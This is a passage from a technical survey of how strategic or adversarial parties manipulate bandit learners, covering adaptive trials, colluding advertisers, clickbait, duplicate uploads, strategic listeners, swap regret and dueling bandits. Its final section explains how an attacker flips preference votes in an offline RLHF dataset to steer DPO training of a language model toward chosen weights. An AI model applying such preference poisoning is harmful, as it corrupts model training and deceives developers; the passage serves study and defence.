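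The guarantee is weak for a trial of ordinary size. With 100 patients on a treatment and 10% prescient contamination, it ensures only that the recorded median lies between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the true distribution, at 95% confidence. Medians are also of little use when the only outcome is whether each patient recovers. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) studies the problem for averages.

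### Rerunning the randomisation

A *re-randomisation test* needs no assumption about how outcomes change over time. Statisticians keep the outcomes in their recorded order, redraw the treatments many times with the trial's own rule, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. For the ECMO trial, with the same assumptions about the urn, the chance of drawing the actual allocation is

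$$\frac12 \cdot \frac13 \cdot \frac{3}{13} = \frac{1}{26} \approx 3.8\%.$$

No other allocation gives as large a difference in survival. In another 1.3% of reruns, all twelve infants receive ECMO, so there is no control group for comparison. If statisticians count these reruns as being as extreme as the actual result, the p-value rises to 5.1%, so whether the trial is significant at the 5% level depends on that choice.

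Robertson and colleagues recommend such tests to guard against unknown drift but warn that they can have less power. The tests assume that outcomes are independent of the allocations when the treatments are equally good. Drift does not violate this assumption, but an investigator can violate it by choosing patients to fit the allocation they expect. The tests also don't correct false outcomes, because every rerun reuses them.

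### Safeguards and regulation

Protection against these manipulations therefore depends largely on who can see the data. Robertson and colleagues say that an independent statistician will usually have to handle the interim results and randomisation. Alternatively, a data manager can send the results to an outside company that updates the odds. GMP Compliance's *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* summarises similar advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wants investigators and participants to know as little as possible about adaptive changes. For example, if interim results lead to a larger trial, the sponsor could tell hospitals that recruitment is not yet complete without giving them the new target.

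Limits on allocation also help. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 423 patients, three new treatments and a standard one. Reserving every fourth patient for the standard treatment raised the power of the Gittins rule from 43% to about 93%. The average number of successes fell from 198 to 182, still above the 148 under equal randomisation. A reserved share also limits the effect of false reports about the standard treatment, as constant exploration does on a website.

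FDA guidance also covers computer simulations of adaptive designs. Statisticians can simulate many trials of equally good treatments and make the final test stricter if too many give a positive result. This controls errors only in the situations they simulate, so simulations with untampered data do not show what tampering would do.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common guidelines for drug regulators, is preparing a guideline on adaptive trials called E20. The consultation draft, ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), was endorsed on 25 June 2025. The FDA released the US version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), in September as a draft that is not for implementation and contains only non-binding recommendations. The European Medicines Agency also collected comments, which will go to the ICH working group for the next stage,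 according to EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline*. Drug companies and industry groups objected to having to justify an adaptive design in more detail than a conventional one, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, February 2026).

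## Advertisers and content creators who game the learner

Strategic arms, such as advertisers who want more traffic, can manipulate the learner without breaking into a data pipeline. They can hold back part of what a visit earned, pay for discounts, write misleading headlines or upload the same item many times.

### Keeping the reward

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies arms that collect the reward and decide how much of it to pass on. Suppose a platform uses Exp3 to send each visitor to one of two advertisers. Advertiser 1 earns 1 from every visitor and advertiser 2 earns 0.8, but the platform sees only what they pay.

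If the two compete, advertiser 1 pays slightly more than 0.8 per visit, gets nearly all the traffic and keeps about 0.2 each time. Advertiser 2 gets almost nothing. If both pay nothing, the platform earns nothing from either, so Exp3 sends each about half the visitors. Advertiser 1 then averages a profit of 0.5 per visit to the platform and advertiser 2 averages 0.4, so both do better than when they compete.

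Exp3 has no regret in this case, because neither advertiser ever paid anything.

Each advertiser might still be tempted to start paying and take all the traffic. When advertisers can see each other's payments, they can prevent this by threatening to hand over everything they earn from the moment the other pays something. Until then, each pays nothing. Braverman and colleagues analyse this threat for two advertisers who earn 1 from every visit they receive. If advertiser 1 breaks the agreement, advertiser 2 pays 1 on every later visit. The platform then loses whatever advertiser 1 keeps from a visit, because it could have chosen advertiser 2 and received the full 1. The threat works because the algorithm's regret bound limits the total the platform can lose this way. With the usual bound for Exp3, advertiser 1 can keep about 1,670 over the rest of a million visits, whereas the agreement was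 worth up to 500,000.

Advertisers usually can't see what their rivals pay, only who gets the visitors. They can still collude by keeping their shares of visitors equal. With two advertisers, each pays a small amount $\theta$ if it has had fewer visits than its rival and the algorithm is also less likely to choose it next, and otherwise pays nothing. A low-regret learner favors the advertiser that is paying, which evens out the shares. An advertiser that still falls far behind concludes that the other has cheated and pays everything from then on.

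If the learner's regret is at most $\delta$, the advertisers can set $\theta = \sqrt{\delta/T}$, and the platform receives at most about $\sqrt{\delta T}$. For a million visits, the smallest $\delta$ the theorem covers is about 3,700. The platform then receives at most about 61,000, compared with 800,000 under competition.

Suppose the best and second-best of $K$ advertisers earn $v_1$ and $v_2$ per visitor. Sharing the traffic equally gives the best advertiser an average of $v_1/K$ per visit, while competing would give it $v_1 - v_2$. The proof therefore requires $v_1 - v_2$ to be at most $v_1/K$. With ten advertisers, the second-best must earn at least 90% as much as the best. Two advertisers can collude whatever the gap in their earnings, by dividing the traffic in proportion to those earnings, but Braverman and colleagues leave open whether more than two can do this.

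They also point out that their result shows only that bad equilibria exist, not that every equilibrium is bad or that advertisers would find the bad ones. The advertisers need to know each other's earnings and, if payments are secret, to calculate the algorithm's next choice. A mistake could set off the punishment, which would benefit the platform.

### Charging the second-highest price

To restore its revenue, the platform can run something like a second-price auction:

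1. It chooses each advertiser once and treats the payment $w$ as a report of that advertiser's average earnings $\mu$.
2. It tells the advertiser with the highest report what the second-highest was. That advertiser gets nearly all the remaining visits but must pay this amount each time. After one wrong payment, the platform stops choosing it.
3. At the end, every advertiser gets a few free visits, and the number rises with the logarithm of its report.

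An advertiser that does not win earns an expected total of

$$(\mu - w) + \mu + (u + \log w)\,\mu,$$

where $u$ is a constant that the platform sets. The three terms are what it keeps from the first visit, one free visit, and the free visits that depend on its report. The derivative with respect to $w$ is $\mu/w - 1$, so the total is highest at $w = \mu$. The winner has the same incentive, since its own report doesn't affect the price it pays. In the example, the platform collects 0.8 on all but about eight of a million visits.

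Braverman and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee the second-highest average plus a fixed fraction, however small, of the gap between it and the highest. An advertiser with high earnings can always imitate one with lower earnings and keep the rest.

Honesty is a *dominant strategy* here: it is best for each advertiser whatever the others do. This requires that advertisers know their own averages and that those averages stay fixed. If advertisers don't know their averages, the platform can first give them about $T^{2/3}$ free visits to learn them. In a variant, the platform judges the winner by its average payment, so one low payment does not disqualify it. This variant also works when some advertisers pass on everything they earn.

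Dominant strategies do not protect the platform from bribes. If advertiser 2 reports 0.4 instead of 0.8, it gives up only about 0.15 in free visits and first-visit earnings over the whole run. Advertiser 1 then saves 0.4 on each of a million visits, so it could easily pay advertiser 2 to report the lower value.

### Arms that can hide a sale but not invent one

The second-price rule also lets an arm pay more than it has just earned. For example, an advertiser that makes a sale worth 1 on 80% of visits and pays a fixed price of 0.8 per visit pays even when there is no sale. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) considers arms that can pass on at most what they have received. Its example is an online shop that could hide a sale from the platform but could not make one up.

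Under this restriction, the earlier approach adds a loss of order $T^{2/3}$ for the platform. The platform tries each arm for a fixed period, and an arm could keep everything during that time, so the bonus for honesty has to grow with the length of the period. Ben Yahmed and colleagues replace the fixed period with elimination, as in the click-fraud defences. An arm that withholds looks worse and is eliminated sooner, so it gains less from withholding and a smaller bonus is enough to keep it honest.

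The last remaining arm gets all further visits. The platform dismisses it without a bonus if its average payment falls below the runner-up's and below its own earlier average by more than chance would explain. The other bonuses are cash payments at the end. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that passing everything on to the platform is then a dominant strategy. The platform's regret, measured against the second-highest average and including the bonuses, is of order $\log T$ divided by the gaps between the arms, or $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ if the gaps are very small. For two arms and a million visits, $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ is about 5,300 before constants, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$.

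An arm that withholds by mistake during the elimination phase may be permanently eliminated. As with the auction, the proof assumes that the arms don't collude. If the runner-up agreed to withhold, the winner would have a lower standard to meet and could compensate the runner-up for its lost bonus.

### Self-promotion on a budget

Many advertisers and authors would rather be chosen often than keep a larger share of each reward. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, give the example of restaurants that offer discounts or free dishes to improve their ratings on a recommendation site. Each restaurant can change only its own rewards, by at most $B_i$ in total. They show that ordinary UCB then has expected regret of at most

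$$\sum_i \left[\max\left\{3B_i,\ \frac{81\sigma^2 \log T}{\Delta_i}\right\} + 1 + 3\Delta_i\right],$$

where the sum covers the inferior restaurants. The bounds for Thompson sampling and for ε-greedy with a shrinking exploration rate are of the same order. As long as the combined budget is a vanishing share of $T$, so is the regret.

An author who can only add to their own article's record does much less damage than the outsider in the attacks by Jun and colleagues. By removing at most 50 minutes of reading time from article A's record, that outsider could keep the worse article B on the page for nearly all of a million visits. Suppose instead that B's author can add the same 50 minutes, but only to B's record. After $n$ showings, this raises B's average by at most $50/n$. By the 500th showing, the increase no longer exceeds the 0.1-minute gap between the articles, and it keeps shrinking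 as B is shown more. By the theorem, the site loses at most about 150 minutes, compared with nearly 100,000 under the outsider's attack.

To keep B level with A, B's author would have to add 0.1 minutes every time the site showed B, whereas the outsider had to intervene only on the few visits when the site showed A.

Feng and colleagues prove that under UCB, an arm's best plan is to spend its entire budget the first time the learner chooses it, whatever the other arms do. This holds even though a large early boost brings many early showings, which shrink the arm's uncertainty bonus and dilute the boost. If rewards have a maximum, the arm raises each one to the maximum until the budget runs out. When all arms follow this plan, regret grows in proportion to the budget, so the regret bound can't be much lower. In simulations with three arms over 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in a straight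 line with the budget for all three algorithms, and Thompson sampling did best.

The upper bounds hold even if the arms are not in equilibrium. Arms that make mistakes only waste their budgets, and arms that cooperate count as a single manipulator with their combined budget. The bounds do require that nobody lowers the best arm's rewards. If B's author could pay A's author to make A worse, the small-budget attack would be possible again. A fixed budget may also be unrealistic for a restaurant that earns enough from each new customer to pay for the next discount.

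### Clickbait

A headline can raise an article's click rate without falsifying any data. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, let each creator choose a click rate $s$ between 0 and 1 at the start, through the headline or thumbnail. The creator wants as many clicks as possible. Readers who click get an average satisfaction of $\mu$, which the creator can't change. The platform values clicks and satisfaction but dislikes headlines that promise too much or too little. One way to express this is

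$$u(s,\mu) = s\mu - \lambda(s-\mu)^2.$$

The platform's preferred click rate is then $s^*(\mu) = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\right)\mu$. With $\lambda = 5$ and a satisfaction of $\mu = 0.8$, this rate is 0.88, which gives the platform 0.672 per visit, compared with 0.6 for a headline that everyone clicks on.

The problem remains even if the platform knows the quality of every article. If it always shows the article with the highest satisfaction, that article's creator has no reason to limit exaggeration and chooses a click rate of 1. The platform could instead choose the article with the highest $u$, but if the next-best article has a satisfaction of 0.7, that article can give a $u$ of at most about 0.51. The best creator therefore still wins with a click rate of 1, and the platform loses 0.072 on every visit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that both rules have regret proportional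 to $T$ in every equilibrium whenever exaggeration by the best creator hurts the platform and no other article is equally good.

Their algorithm, UCB-S, adds a threat of elimination. It shows the article with the highest upper confidence limit for satisfaction and keeps intervals for both numbers,

$$\hat s \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}}, \qquad \hat\mu \pm \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{m}},$$

where $n$ counts showings and $m$ counts clicks. If no click rate in the first interval equals $s^*(\mu)$ for any $\mu$ in the second, the platform never chooses that article again. Once it has eliminated every article, it picks among all of them at random. A creator who uses the preferred rate is almost never eliminated by mistake.

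Suppose the best creator chooses a click rate of 1 in a run of a million visits. If the averages are close to their true values, UCB-S eliminates the article after about 8,500 showings. If the creator instead chose 0.89 rather than 0.88, UCB-S would not detect it during the run, but the platform would lose only about 500 in total. The guarantee is approximate because such small exaggerations go undetected. In every Nash equilibrium (where no creator can gain by changing only their own click rate), the best creators exceed the preferred rate by at most order $\sqrt{K\log T/T}$. The platform's regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, and no mechanism can do much better. Creators of weaker articles can exaggerate more, since the platform shows their articles too rarely to measure the click rates precisely.

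The simulation had four creators adjust their click rates over time rather than assuming an equilibrium. Their satisfaction levels ranged from 0.675 to 0.75. All started with a click rate of 1 and, after each of 20 periods of 50,000 visits, changed it in the direction that seemed likely to bring more clicks. UCB-S did worse than ordinary UCB at first, because it eliminated all four creators and chose at random. By the end of the UCB-S runs, the best creator was close to the preferred rate, and the others exaggerated more the worse their articles were. Under ordinary UCB, all four stayed near 1 and regret remained high.

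That early phase shows how much the platform loses when creators do not respond to the threat. In the example with satisfaction levels of 0.8 and 0.7, the platform loses about 0.16 per visit without the better article, more than twice what it lost from the clickbait. The threat benefits the platform only if the best creator understands it and the platform rarely has to carry it out.

Creators could also defeat UCB-S by colluding. Suppose two creators have equally good articles with a satisfaction of 0.8. If both use the preferred rate of 0.88, each gets about 440,000 clicks in a million visits. If both agree on a rate of 1, UCB-S soon eliminates them and then divides the traffic at random, which gives each about 500,000. This agreement is not an equilibrium, because a creator who went back to 0.88 would avoid elimination and get about 870,000 clicks. The equilibrium guarantee therefore doesn't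 cover creators who can enforce such an agreement. It also doesn't cover creators who change their headlines during the run, a case Kleine Buening and colleagues leave for future work.

### Uploading the same item many times

UCB tries each arm until it has enough data on that arm, even if several arms are copies of one item. Shin, Lee and Ok prove in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) that under UCB1, a creator can always expect to gain by registering more copies of everything they offer, however many they have already registered.

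For example, suppose article A has a click rate of 10% and article B has a click rate of 5%. The table uses UCB1's formula for a million visits and assumes that each article's observed click rate stays close to its true rate.

| Copies of B | Showings of B | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 450 |
| 20 | 178,000 | 8,900 |
| 100 | 753,000 | 38,000 |

A platform could look for duplicates, but Shin and colleagues note that such checks can be expensive or unreliable. They ask what a platform can do if it knows only which creator owns each item. Choosing a creator at random and then one of that creator's items would remove the incentive to make copies, but weak creators would get as much traffic as good ones.

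Their algorithm, H-UCB, applies UCB twice. It first chooses a creator based on the combined record of all their items, then chooses one of that creator's items. A hundred copies of B now share the roughly 9,000 showings that one copy would have had. If a creator has several different items, copies also make it harder for the algorithm to find the best one, which lowers the creator's income. Not copying is therefore a dominant strategy, and the platform's regret is of order $\log T$ when creators follow it.

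Copies neither help nor hurt a creator with a single item, however, so Shin and colleagues suggest a small registration fee to discourage copying. They also designed a second version, RH-UCB, for creators who copy irrationally. It samples from each creator's items and explores creators more, which keeps regret at order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ even if some creators upload endless copies. Neither version would help if creators could open many accounts, since the platform would count each account as a separate creator.

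### Misreported features

Sellers often supply the descriptions that a contextual bandit uses. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024) study sellers who see how well their product suits each visitor but can misreport its features to get chosen more often. The reward still depends on the true features. Kleine Buening et al. prove that LinUCB has regret proportional to $T$ in every equilibrium, unless the problem is so easy that even choosing at random would avoid this. Every seller claims to be the best match on every visit, so the platform learns nothing from the reports.

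Their remedy is a *grim trigger*, a term from the theory of repeated games for a threat to stop cooperating forever after a betrayal. In the simpler version, the platform already knows how features translate into rewards. It chooses the seller who promises the most and keeps a running total of what each seller has promised and delivered. Once a seller has been chosen $n$ times, the platform eliminates it if its total promises exceed its total rewards by more than $2\sqrt{n\log T}$. If $T$ is a million visits, a seller with a click rate of 5% who always promises 10% would be eliminated after about 22,000 showings.

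If the platform does not know the weights on the features, sellers can distort its estimates of them. The full version, OptGTM, fits a separate model to each seller's reports and rewards instead of trying to find the true weights. It eliminates a seller if even a low estimate of the seller's predicted rewards exceeds a high estimate of the actual rewards. Since one seller's data never enters another's model, a group of sellers cannot get an honest competitor eliminated by distorting a shared estimate.

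Honesty is only an approximate equilibrium under OptGTM. With $K$ sellers, $d$ features and $T$ visits, a seller can gain at most order $d\sqrt{KT}$ extra showings by lying, and the platform's regret has the same order if everyone is honest. The regret bound that covers every exact equilibrium is $K^2$ times as large. With ten sellers, five features and a million visits, that bound is about 1.6 million before constants, which is more than the number of visits and so guarantees nothing.

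The simulations were more encouraging. Five sellers adjusted their reported features over 20 periods of 10,000 visits. LinUCB did better than OptGTM while the sellers were still honest, but by the end it did almost as badly as random choice. OptGTM's regret hardly changed. Sellers still altered their reported features, but this had little effect on which sellers it chose.

The proofs also assume that sellers never make themselves look worse than they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails, in which a seller who is the best choice on only half of the visits can appear to be the best on all of them by occasionally promising too little. OptGTM also permanently eliminates sellers who honestly overestimate their product for long enough, and if it eliminates everyone, it stops choosing and earns nothing.

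*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) evaluates each seller against a model fitted to all the other sellers' data. A seller can't influence the standard it is held to, and the platform can pool the sellers' data. Honesty is again an approximate equilibrium, in which regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$. In every equilibrium, regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{KT}$. For the same ten sellers, this bound is about 8,200 before constants, compared with 1.6 million for OptGTM.

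However, this design depends on most of the other sellers being honest. If nine sellers reported half their true quality, the model fitted to their data would predict twice the real reward for each unit of quality. An honest tenth seller would then appear to have promised twice as much as they delivered. If all ten instead reported double their true quality, every prediction would match the results, and the test would not detect the lie. OptGTM's separate models prevent the first kind of collusion, but they need more data because no seller's record helps the platform judge another.

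## Users whose clicks and votes react to the learner

Creators manipulate a recommender to get their own work chosen, and users can manipulate it too, by clicking or voting to influence what they will see next. A listener might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want a month of similar ones. These users are real people, unlike invented accounts, and nobody alters their feedback, but it no longer shows what they like.

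### Listeners who train their recommender

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people do this. They recruited 750 participants, analysed data from 657, and had each one use a purpose-built music player for two five-minute sessions. They told a random half to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the rest that the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such information.

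The player chose songs at random throughout. No bandit algorithm was running, so differences in behaviour came from what participants believed.

Participants told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told about listening time. The second group also gave about three fewer ratings than participants given no information, although the second group's instructions didn't mention ratings. Participants apparently assumed that music services normally learn from likes. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings, skipped three more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback.

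In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on real platforms. ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Some participants had given a "like" to a Blink-182 song they disliked, to get more rock or punk. A bandit that pools listeners' data would count such a like in the song's favor and play the song to other people.

Cen and colleagues warn that strategic feedback can also mislead a platform that compares two algorithms. The new algorithm might collect more likes because its suggestions are worse and users are trying to correct it. The experiment did not measure whether strategic feedback gets people better recommendations.

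### Fans who promote a song together

One listener has little influence on what others hear, but a group may have more. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who each add the same new song to one of their playlists and change nothing else. The recommender was a neural network that the streaming service Deezer has used to continue playlists. They trained it on a fixed set of a million Spotify playlists. It did not learn from responses to its own suggestions, so it was not a bandit either.

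The network learns which songs tend to follow which, so the position of the new song matters. A small group does best by placing it directly after the rarest song in each playlist, because few other playlists contain that song and a single fan can determine what the network predicts will follow it. A larger group can place the new song before the most common songs in its playlists, so that many fans influence the network's predictions in similar contexts.

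When the new song was placed after rare songs in about 200 playlists, the network recommended it 23 times as often as its share of the training playlists would suggest. Random placement had no effect. With 1,000 playlists, the song was recommended 16 times as often as its share would suggest when placed after rare songs, and 3.4 times as often when placed at random. The highest figure was 25 times, which is given for 60 playlists in the paper's introduction but for about 250 in its results section. With 250, the song would appear in the suggestions for about 0.6% of playlists.

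Fans need to know which songs are rare in the training data, but public streaming counts were a good substitute. Using these counts, a group with 10,000 playlists achieved over 85% of the full effect. The lost recommendations came from songs at all levels of popularity. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that famous artists could use the same method.

Fans would face another obstacle against a bandit, because other listeners would hear the song and could skip it. The group attack on rankings by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which they also describe as collective action, avoids this problem by first giving the rival items many zeros.

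### When the first choice decides everything

Users who react to what they have seen create a problem for the usual measure of success. Suppose a site has two articles, A and B, and one regular reader. If the site shows A on the first visit, the reader loses interest and never clicks again. If the site shows B first, the reader clicks on every later visit, whatever the site shows.

The site happens to start with A. After that, neither article would get a click, so switching articles on any single visit would not help, and the site's ordinary regret is zero. Yet always showing B would have earned nearly a million clicks in a million visits. An algorithm could even keep its ordinary regret low by driving readers away, because no alternative would then look better.

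Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* to correct this. Let $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the choices $a_1$ to $a_t$. Policy regret is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right].$$

Ordinary regret uses $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$ in the first sum. This is the reward for showing article $a$ in round $t$ to a reader who has already seen the articles the site actually showed in earlier rounds. In the example, a site that picks its first article by tossing a coin has an expected policy regret of about $T/2$.

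No algorithm can avoid policy regret that grows linearly with $T$ against users with unlimited memory. With $K$ arms, every algorithm has some arm that it plays first with probability at least $1/K$. A reader who leaves for good after seeing that arm first causes a policy regret of about $T/K$ or more, whatever the algorithm learns later. Exp3's guarantee covers only ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary who gives each arm a loss equal to Exp3's current probability of choosing it. Exp3 drifts towards choosing the arms with equal probability and, with two arms, keeps losing about ½ per round. If the learner always played the same arm, the adversary's simulated copy of Exp3 would lower that arm's probability, and the losses would shrink.

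The outlook is better if users react only to the last $m$ choices. The site can then run an ordinary algorithm in blocks. It shows one article for $\tau$ visits, gives the algorithm the average reward and asks for the next choice. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ decisions is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau\, R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The second term covers the first $m$ visits of each block, when users are still reacting to the previous block. Longer blocks reduce this term but leave fewer decisions to learn from. For Exp3, the best block length gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With two articles, a million visits and $m = 1$, blocks of 71 visits limit policy regret to about 28,000 clicks, compared with 1,670 for Exp3's ordinary regret.

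### Readers who dislike change

A reader who is annoyed whenever the page changes reacts only to the current choice and the one before it. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) models this by adding one unit of loss for every switch. It proves that under partial feedback, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With full feedback, order $\sqrt T$ is possible despite the switching penalty. Without the penalty, both kinds of feedback allow order $\sqrt T$. Over a million visits, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, before constants.

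In the proof, every article has the same loss $W_t + \tfrac12$ in round $t$, except that the best article's loss is lower by a small amount $\varepsilon$. $W_t$ changes from round to round. With full feedback, the site observes every article's loss and can identify the best article immediately. Under partial feedback, a loss of 0.48 could come from the best article in an average round or from another article in a slightly better round. To distinguish the two, the site has to switch articles and compare the losses before and after.

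$W_t$ must change in a way that makes each comparison uninformative. If its values were independent from round to round, the site could stay with each article for a long time, compare the averages and find the best one after $K-1$ switches. A simple random walk would prevent that but would drift outside the permitted range. Dekel and colleagues instead link each round to an earlier one, which they find by writing the round number in binary and changing its last 1 to 0. Round 180 (10110100) takes its value from round 176 (10110000), plus random noise. Each value contains at most about $\log_2 T$ noise terms, so it stays in range. Each switch also separates at most about $\log_2 T$ rounds from the ones they are linked to, which limits what the site can learn from the switch.

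Ignoring logarithms, the site needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ switches to find the best article and loses about $\varepsilon T$ if it doesn't. Both quantities equal $T^{2/3}$ when $\varepsilon = T^{-1/3}$. Dekel and colleagues also show that an adversary can make any algorithm with ordinary regret of order $\sqrt T$ switch on the order of $T$ times, up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that performs well when switching carries no penalty may therefore keep irritating such readers.

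In the preprint *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, Gan (2026) claims the exact rate, $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)$, slightly better than blocks can achieve. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random within each block and gives the most weight to results close to a switch. For two articles and a million visits, the formula gives about 2,300, compared with 12,600 without the logarithm.

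### Exploiting a learner with no regret

A user can also profit from a learner by choosing when to change behaviour. Suppose a shop's algorithm shows a regular customer one of three offers each day, and the customer chooses each time whether to shop thriftily or spend freely.

| Offer | Shop earns, thrifty day | Shop earns, spending day | Customer gains, thrifty day | Customer gains, spending day |
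|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget item | 0.55 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bundle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Luxury item | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The customer would like to spend freely and get the bundle. But if they always spend freely, the shop learns to offer the luxury item, which gains them nothing. If they are thrifty on a random half of days, the shop profits equally from the bundle and the luxury item. Assuming the shop then chooses the bundle, the customer gains 0.5 per day on average. This is the game's *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can gain by committing to a fixed, possibly random, way of acting when the other side responds as well as it can.

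Now suppose the customer is thrifty for 500 days and then spends freely for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, the shop always shows the offer with the highest total earnings so far, counting what each offer would have earned on every day. For the first 500 days it shows the budget item, and the customer gains 250. The totals are then 275 for the budget item, 250 for the bundle and 0 for the luxury item. The bundle takes the lead 50 days after the customer starts spending freely. The luxury item's total grows faster but catches up with the bundle's only on the last day. The customer therefore gets the bundle for 450 days and gains 700 in all, instead of 500.

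The shop has no regret, because it earns 500 and neither the bundle nor the luxury item would have earned more if shown throughout. The customer's plan is fixed in advance, so policy regret equals ordinary regret and doesn't reveal the problem either. *Swap regret* reveals it, because it measures what the learner would have gained by replacing one arm with another wherever it chose the first. The shop would have earned another 225 by showing the luxury item instead of the bundle on those 450 days.

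Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that if a learner's swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, such a customer can exceed the Stackelberg value by only a vanishing amount per round. With only two arms, low ordinary regret is enough because it implies low swap regret, which is why the example needs three offers. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse: if a learner doesn't have low swap regret, then in some game an opponent can exceed the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to $T$.

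Learners are easy to exploit in this way if they almost stop choosing an arm once its total falls far enough behind another's. Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg call such learners *mean-based*, a term Xu and colleagues use for a different condition. Exp3 behaves similarly in long runs because its weights depend on estimated totals. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) argues that these learners are predictable but not necessarily exploitable, since they can have low regret in these games. The shop in the example fits this description because it earns 500 whether the customer times the change or randomises, though a shop that recognised the change in behaviour would have earned more.

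Customers may also find such plans hard to work out. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that planning against any deterministic mean-based learner is computationally hard in general. Low swap regret is also a limited defence. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that the opponent's gain can take a very long time to fall to the Stackelberg value. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that an opponent can manipulate two learners together even if each has low swap regret. In its example, both learners try to match the opponent's choice, while the opponent wants them to make different choices.

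### Votes between two options

Some services ask people which of two options they prefer. In a *dueling bandit*, the learner chooses two arms in each round and observes only which one wins. A common model gives each arm a hidden quality $r$ and assumes that A beats B with probability

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A's quality is 0.4 higher, it wins about 60% of votes.

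A manipulator can change a vote only by flipping it, which takes a win from one arm and gives it to the other. If A leads B by 600 votes to 400, flipping 101 of A's votes puts B ahead, while someone adding false votes for B would need 201. Random mistakes do much less harm. If a random 20% of all voters press the wrong button, A still wins 56% of the votes. Strategic voters don't need access to the records to flip a vote, since they can vote against their own preference.

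*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) presents a learner for options with $d$ known features when an adversary flips $C$ of the votes. The learner gives less weight to comparisons with high uncertainty, as the method by He and colleagues does for numerical rewards. Its regret is again of order $d\sqrt T + dC$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how clearly votes reflect quality. With ten features and a million rounds, 1,000 flipped votes would about double the bound.

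### Flipped preferences in language-model training

Developers use such votes to fine-tune language models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In online RLHF, people judge the model's responses while it is learning, so a false vote can affect which responses they see next, as in a dueling bandit. Offline RLHF uses a fixed dataset, so a false vote can't change which comparisons the developers collect, but no new votes arrive to correct it. Flipping votes in such a dataset is more like altering a news site's log overnight than attacking a bandit while it runs.

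Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who flips votes to make training produce a particular model. The training method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model on voters' comparisons of responses without first estimating rewards. In their simplified version, each response has fixed features and training adjusts one set of weights $\theta$.

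For comparison $i$, let $v_i$ be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. The comparison contributes $\beta(\sigma(z_i)-1)v_i$ to the gradient, which training uses to update the weights. The term $z_i$ measures how strongly the model already favours the preferred response, relative to the model it started from, and $\beta$ is a training setting. Flipping the vote changes the contribution to $\beta\sigma(z_i)v_i$, a difference of $\beta v_i$ whatever the current weights are.

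The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training begins. Training ends where the total gradient is zero. If the honest data give a gradient of $g^\dagger$ at the attacker's target weights, the flips must cancel it:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}} \beta v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

Each $v_i$ has length at most 2, so the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 20, the minimum is 100 flips. Deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed two approximate methods. They tested both methods on artificial data and on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of comparisons.

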